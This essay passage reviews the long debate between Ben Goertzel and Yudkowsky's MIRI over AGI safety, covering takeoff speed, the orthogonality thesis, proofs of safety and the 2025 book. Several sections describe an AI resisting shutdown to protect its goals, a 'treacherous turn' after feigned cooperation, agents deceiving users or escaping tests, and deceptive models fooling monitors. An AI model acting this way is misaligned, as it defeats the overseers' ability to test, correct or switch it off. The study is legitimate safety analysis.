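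Goertzel had been trying to fund AGI since 1997 through market prediction, gene analysis and virtual pets. In 2001 he had also tried to raise money on the Extropians list from people who believed in the idea, and a token sale let him raise it from far more of them. As long as the tokens kept their value, he also didn't have to depend on the kind of customers who had pulled Peter Voss's company away from research.

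Goertzel moved his main base from Hong Kong to the countryside near Seattle in 2020, and he leads both the SingularityNET and OpenCog foundations. OpenCog's current version, Hyperon, is a rewrite of the original software. It still stores knowledge in a network of Atoms, and it adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of that network. A program can therefore inspect and change itself or another program with the same tools it uses for any other knowledge. This is a cleaner approach to a goal Goertzel had from the start, when he treated the whole Webmind engine as one program that would learn to improve itself.

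### The Institute becomes MIRI

The Institute took longer to settle on a direction. According to Edge's *Michael Vassar*, Vassar was president until January 2012, then left to work on a medical-research company. By then Muehlhauser, the former intern, was executive director. He had taken over an organisation that ran conferences, a fellowship program and rationality training alongside its research. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors.

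In December 2012 the Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated educational organisation. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. That April, Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that this work should come before any attempt to build an AGI. The Institute was now making it a priority, more than five years after it began paying programmers to work on OpenCog.

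The Institute had not completely given up the idea of building an AI. Its mission, according to its filings from 2013 to 2015, was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The last item in the filings' list of ways to do this was to implement such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

One of the first mathematical problems its researchers worked on was a precise version of a question Yudkowsky and Goertzel had argued about in 2002, whether an AI's goals can survive repeated rewriting. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with a better version that follows the same rule, it has to know that whatever the new version proves will be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of mathematics can prove this about itself. The AI could approve a successor that reasons with a weaker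 system, but that successor would need a weaker one again, and after enough rewrites the AI could prove very little.

Another problem was how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it will not achieve the goal if it is off. One idea is to compensate it, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the off button. It then has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to the next machine it builds.

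Results like these clarified the difficulties but did not resolve them, and they concerned idealised reasoners very different from OpenCog or any other working system. Donors still funded the research. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years. The yearly amount was about ten times the Institute's entire planned budget for 2008. In 2021 the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of ether.

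In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities in 2023. It now expected human extinction if AI development continued as it was, and no longer thought that AI safety research would advance fast enough to prevent this. It put policy and public communication first but continued some technical research. It called for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better and could prevent their misuse.

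Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had made almost the same prediction about one small company's software in January 2005. He now applied it to the whole industry and asked governments to keep every dangerous developer away from AGI, which Bugaj and Goertzel had argued in 2007 was impossible.

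## Where the two sides disagreed and what later evidence says

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute began his written debate with Goertzel by listing what they agreed on. Both thought AGI was likely this century and would completely transform the world, whether the takeoff was slow or hard. They thought it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. They also thought people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Muehlhauser told Bill Hibbard in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that Pei Wang, who had designed much of Webmind's reasoning, accepted the same list.

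The two sides disagreed about whether people can learn to make strong AIs safe by experimenting on weak ones, how sudden a takeoff would be, how hard it is to give a machine human values, and whether anyone can prove a machine safe.

Both men also admitted that they held beliefs they could not prove. Goertzel recalled a class at Rutgers University in 2010, where Muehlhauser's co-author Anna Salamon told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she talked about random minds. He answered that nobody was building a random mind, and she then claimed only that the risk was not zero. He asked the Institute to argue properly for the stronger claim, withdraw it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal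 argument for it that satisfied him.

Goertzel made a matching admission a few weeks later. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he said he strongly felt that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out kind if people raised it well, but he could only argue that this was plausible. He added that people need much less confidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. Democracies generally work this way, but that doesn't settle who should have to prove their case here. The founder of an ordinary company mostly risks money that investors chose to give him, while a failed superintelligence would kill people who had no say in it.

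He promised to stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity, but he did not say what experimental result would also make him stop.

### Learning from weak systems

In his 2015 article on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel applied his plan for experiments to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky had described much the same thing to him in 2003. Goertzel accepted that nobody could rule out such a turn, but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AIs well below human intelligence to find out when they turn on their makers and whether a good relationship with those makers prevents it.

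At the time there was little to test, but that changed with large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from enormous amounts of text. They are far more general than Novamente's virtual pets, and their developers train them to be helpful. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that people can meaningfully influence these models' behaviour through training, which he sees as an encouraging hint that machines can learn values.

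Nate Soares draws the opposite lesson from the same models. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared training to evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to foods that were good for them. Then people invented fast food and Oreos, and the same taste began to make them ill. Soares thinks training similarly gives an AI drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour today but will probably produce different behaviour once the AI has more options.

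Unlike the danger in Yudkowsky's 2003 story, this one does not require deception. An AI of this kind could be sincerely helpful for years, so its developers would have no lie to detect. But the analogy with evolution understates how well developers can anticipate problems. Evolution could not test humans on Oreos before Oreos existed, whereas researchers can put a model in a simulated world, give it powers it has never had, and retrain it if it behaves badly. They will still miss some situations.

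Both sides can also claim a model's misbehaviour as evidence. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deceives its users or breaks out of a test, Yudkowsky can say that it did not learn what its makers meant to teach it. Goertzel can answer that the problem appeared in a weak system, while people can still study it, as he predicted. Such incidents cannot settle the question by themselves. It matters more whether a remedy that works on one model still works on a much stronger one.

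Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, and how much it proves depends on how well a dangerous AI can hide its intentions. Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. A sincere model passes every test, while a clumsy pretender has a 90% chance of passing each one. If the model passes twenty independent tests, the chance that it is pretending falls from 50% to about 11%. If a pretender would pass each test 99.9% of the time, the same results lower that chance only to 49.5%. Goertzel is therefore right that testing weak systems is informative, and Yudkowsky is right that the tests become less informative as the systems become more dangerous.

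In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. The three have an interest in the matter because they were defending their own AI work against people who said it would destroy the world. Their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is still reasonable, because if bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour counts for nothing, no experiment on today's AI could count against it.

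But Soares's version does predict something researchers can check, which is that good behaviour will break down when an AI gains many more options. If several generations of models kept their values through large jumps in ability, without fresh training to correct them each time, that would be real evidence against him, though not conclusive, because nobody can safely test an AI strong enough to take over.

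### How sudden a takeoff would be

Goertzel and Yudkowsky once thought the likelihood of a hard takeoff was their most important disagreement, but they now barely disagree about it. In 2010 Goertzel said he could not estimate the odds. By 2015 he sided with Bostrom against Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. Goertzel thought the gap would be much shorter.

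Goertzel gave more precise figures in 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he still expects human-level AGI in about 2029, though it could come a couple of years earlier or slip to 2032. He thinks it would become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and far more so one or two years later, or possibly even faster. Yudkowsky had been urging him since 2000 to plan for roughly this scenario.

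Goertzel reasons that a human-level AGI could rewrite its own software to run 10 to 100 times more efficiently on the same machines. Better chips might add another factor of about 100 within a year or two. Together, these gains would multiply performance by 1,000 to 10,000, which would take 20 to 27 years if computing power doubled every two years.

He expects the first stage to take months instead of a week only because the AGI might be cautious about modifying itself, as a person would be about upgrading their own brain with a soldering iron. An arms race could remove this caution, and he fears a contest in which an American and a Chinese AI each have to modify themselves faster than the other. He therefore considers the period between the first AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

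This timetable makes his original plan much harder. He had wanted humanity to study early AGIs and then decide together whether to go on. A year is very little time for that, especially if rival governments control the machines. People would have to do most of the learning before AGI arrives, by studying systems like today's language models, which he thinks have the wrong architecture.

Whether a takeoff would be so fast depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In his 2015 article, Goertzel quotes at length from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, when computing speed was doubling every two years. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling would continue to take two years of research, and that AIs would take over the research once computers matched the human brain, which he calculated would happen in 2021. The AIs would then work twice as fast after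 each doubling, so the first would take two years, each later one would take half as long as the last, and the whole series would end within four years. He has since disowned parts of the essay.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Changing that assumption changes the result completely.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the first four doublings, in years | Result |
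|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Runaway growth within 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Runaway growth within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady doubling |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Progress slows down |

The loop sustains a takeoff only if the researchers speed up faster than the research gets harder. Even the speedup in the top row would stop at some point in practice, because physics limits how fast a computer can run, but Goertzel and Yudkowsky agree that this limit is far above the human brain.

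The table also assumes that AI does all the research. If it does 80% of the work and people do the other 20%, doubling the AI's speed makes the research only about 1.7 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast. AI can therefore greatly help AI researchers without starting a takeoff.

Goertzel points out that language models are already good at mathematics, programming and engineering. This makes a takeoff more plausible, since AI research consists largely of such work. But their skill in these fields doesn't show how much of the research would still have to wait for people, or for experiments that take weeks to run. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and whether the amount of work required is growing faster than that speedup.

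### Understanding human values and acting on them

In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel imagined a superintelligence with the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this goal stupid and doubted that anything so intelligent would have it. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by human standards and would seem sensible to a machine that had it.

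Muehlhauser relied on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel objected to "in principle", writing in 2015 that the laws of physics would in principle let your head reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, that in the real world certain levels of intelligence tend to go with certain kinds of goals.

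The demand for probabilities is fair, but his examples do not provide them. Bostrom had described a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel thought this unlikely because calculating pi is simple and needs no great intelligence. But a simple goal can still use as much intelligence as anyone has. One LessWrong reader replied that people already devote much of their lives to pi, proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to calculate it and building supercomputers for the purpose.

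Muehlhauser also argued that an AI would protect its goals, since an AI that stopped wanting something would be less likely to get it. Goertzel answered in 2015 that AIs free to create completely different successors would beat AIs that insist on preserving themselves and their goals. He thought such a simple competition was unlikely. But if he is right about which AIs would win, that is bad news for people, because the winners would be free to drop goals such as kindness toward humans.

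Language models have changed this argument more than any other. Bostrom's best-known worry was that a machine would carry out an instruction in a horrible way, such as paralysing people's faces into permanent grins when told to make them smile. Today's models rarely misunderstand a request like that. They will suggest a joke, and can explain why paralysing people would be wrong. Anyone who expected machines to remain unable to understand what people mean was wrong.

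Kaj Sotala's distinction between understanding what people want and wanting it still applies to these models. But their understanding should make the problem easier, because developers can try to train a model to act on the concept of kindness it already has instead of defining kindness from scratch. They then have to find out whether the model has adopted the concept as a goal or only learned what kind of answer its trainers reward.

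In his 2025 reply, Goertzel goes further and claims that language models already show that intelligence and values depend on each other. He adds that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people care about a wider range of creatures than other mammals do.

Neither argument is very convincing. Mammals feed and protect their young, which gave them an evolutionary reason to be caring that has little to do with general intelligence. Octopuses are also clever, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another. Training can change a language model's values, which suggests that values are at least partly separate from intelligence. If one developer can train a capable model to be kind, another can probably train an equally capable one to be cruel. Goertzel is right to find the first possibility hopeful, but the second is roughly what the orthogonality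 thesis predicts.

Goertzel has a better argument about how AIs acquire their values. He told Shapira that raising a warm and loving child is "not that hard", and that he thought he had done it with his three adult children. Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion might be built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in, but said it takes a loving upbringing to bring it out. An AI's designers would therefore have to give it a suitable motivational system before anyone could raise it well.

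The blogger Scott Alexander had raised almost the same point with Yudkowsky in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, asking why an AI punished for stealing would not come to believe that stealing is wrong, as most children do. He wondered whether evolution has prepared children to take punishment as a moral lesson, while an AI would learn only to avoid getting caught. If so, researchers might look for the features of a mind that cause this difference. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had named goes wrong at once.

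Goertzel and Yudkowsky both think that upbringing works only on the right kind of mind, but they disagree about whether engineers know how to build one. Goertzel's own design does not obviously avoid the difficulty. In 2015 he argued that the forced smile is mainly a problem for machines that maximise a fixed score, and that an AI could instead absorb human values by living with people. But in the same article he described OpenCog as far more goal-driven than any human. He expected its formal goals only to guide it, and thought they might eventually serve just to get it started. Such loosely held goals would make OpenCog less likely to pursue a badly written goal to the end, but also less likely to keep a good one.

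Goertzel's proposed experiments on early AIs with different goal systems could help settle this if they tested how each AI behaved when it believed nobody could punish it.

### Whether anyone can prove an AI safe

MIRI's mathematicians were still looking for a theory of Friendly AI in 2015. Goertzel wrote that year that their theorems were interesting but had no particular practical implications yet.

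*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, now called the alignment problem. MIRI's later change of strategy showed that he was serious, despite the date.

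This supports Goertzel's old doubts about proof, but Yudkowsky took it as a reason not to build superintelligence at all.

Goertzel has meanwhile become more hopeful about mathematical arguments for AI safety, or at least about his own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed a program of mathematical guarantees, and Goertzel responded in May 2024 with a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". But two years later he told Shapira that he had a "reasonably rigorous math argument" that an AGI that starts out compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself.

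This differs sharply from his earlier views. In 2001 he doubted that the ninety-ninth generation of AIs would still want friendly offspring. As late as 2015 he tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI free to modify itself would probably eventually abandon its original goals.

He says the argument uses fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a repeated process has a point that it leaves unchanged. In some cases the process also pulls nearby points toward it. If you enter any number on a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine button, the display settles at about 0.739. For an AGI, the number would be its values and each press would be a rewrite of its code. If each rewrite removes a tenth of any departure from compassion, almost nothing is left after a hundred rewrites, but if each one makes the departure 5% larger, it grows more than a hundredfold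 over the same number.

The mathematics can show what follows from each assumption, but someone still has to show that a real AGI corrects its errors instead of enlarging them. Whether it would was the main point in dispute between Goertzel and Yudkowsky in 2002.

Goertzel has also tried to show that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind as it grew more intelligent, but he acknowledges that he has not yet convinced even himself. He now thinks an AGI's starting values matter a great deal, which they would not if intelligence pulled values strongly toward compassion. This view brings him closer to Yudkowsky than his attacks on the orthogonality thesis suggest.

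Engineers who build nuclear plants and railways use a less demanding alternative to proof called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers have begun to borrow the idea. For example, a developer might argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that monitoring would catch harmful behavior.

A safety case avoids Goertzel's objection that nobody can define friendliness precisely, because the developer only has to rule out particular disasters. This approach suits a machine that people can contain. But the developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster once it becomes strong, and monitoring only works on a machine that cannot deceive its monitors. A safety case for a superintelligence would eventually have to rely on the machine's goals, and so would run into the problem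 that MIRI could not solve.

### Whether the designs of the 2000s could have worked

In 2005 Yudkowsky said that everyone would die if Novamente succeeded. Novamente never succeeded, and OpenCog has not produced AGI. This is not evidence that he was right or wrong about the danger, because an AI that can barely play fetch doesn't show what a superhuman one would do.

OpenCog's failure to reach human-level AGI counts against Goertzel's forecasts. In 2012 he estimated that the OpenCog design was about half implemented. A few years earlier he had given talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and he later told Shapira that the world hadn't really tried until ChatGPT appeared. That is a fair defence of the forecast as he worded it. OpenCog never had nearly as much money as companies now spend on language models, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with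 that funding, but the lack of money is not evidence that the design would have worked.

The large advances came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Goertzel thinks these networks need other components to reach AGI, and sees some vindication in how companies now use them. The leaked software behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, included about 600,000 lines of conventional code around the language model. Developers also connect models to programs that run code or check mathematical proofs. In his view, they are adding the memory and logical reasoning that his designs had from the start.

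This supports combining different methods to some extent, which Goertzel has recommended since Webmind, but it is much weaker support for OpenCog in particular. Most of the general ability in these products comes from the trained network, while Goertzel expected it to come from carefully designed parts working together. He also says that language models cannot keep learning from experience without losing what they knew before, and that simply making them larger won't fix this. He could still be right, but researchers are improving the models quickly, and similar objections have often been wrong.

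The Institute did not foresee this route either. Yudkowsky thought in 2003 that programmers would have to understand a mental ability thoroughly to build it. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that he would build an AI to use approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning. Developers have instead produced very capable systems that they understand poorly. The prediction about how hard AI would be to build was wrong, but the outcome strengthens the Institute's warning, because it's difficult to check the goals of a machine whose makers cannot explain how it works.

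### The 2025 book and Goertzel's reply

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas page from Ethics Unwrapped.

Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader of his post correctly objected that they don't say this, and that their claim leaves room for an AI built by other methods. Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, is deliberately unlike a language model, so he could agree with much of what they say about large neural networks and still defend his own work. Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't make an exception for him, because they also think that nobody understands intelligence well enough yet to make a superintelligence safe by any method.

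Reviewers disagreed about how well the book makes its case. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they do not fully explain. Goertzel had made a similar complaint about the Institute in 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* attributes the blunt tone partly to strategy, since MIRI thinks the public might respond to someone who states the danger plainly, while more moderate campaigners want to stay on good terms with industry and government.

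Goertzel calls the book's message counterproductive. He thinks fear of AI will either drive development underground, to the least scrupulous people, or persuade governments to hand control to a small elite. He wants many groups around the world to develop AGI openly, partly because he expects a system with thousands of contributors to be less likely to serve one narrow and destructive goal. He also worries that mass unemployment on the way to superintelligence could lead to terrorism and repression in countries that cannot afford to support the unemployed.

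Goertzel's account calls for some caution. He recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to suggest that its staff should perhaps stop, and on the same visit showed him Flare, a programming language he was designing for building AGI. Goertzel presents this as a decades-long contradiction. But in 2008, much closer to the events, Yudkowsky regretted that he had not said "Stop" even in 2001. Goertzel also places his time as the Institute's head of research in the early 2000s, several years too early, so his memory of the dates may be unreliable. Flare itself was consistent with the Institute's plan at the time to build a seed AI.

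When Shapira asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, Goertzel said that nobody has a rational way to estimate it and jokingly answered "π percent." He does think that war and other technologies pose a substantial danger even without AGI. Shapira then asked whether he would turn a dial that made every AI research group in the world work twice as fast. Goertzel said he would, because he expects his own team to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government, and doubling everyone's speed would not change the order in which they finish.
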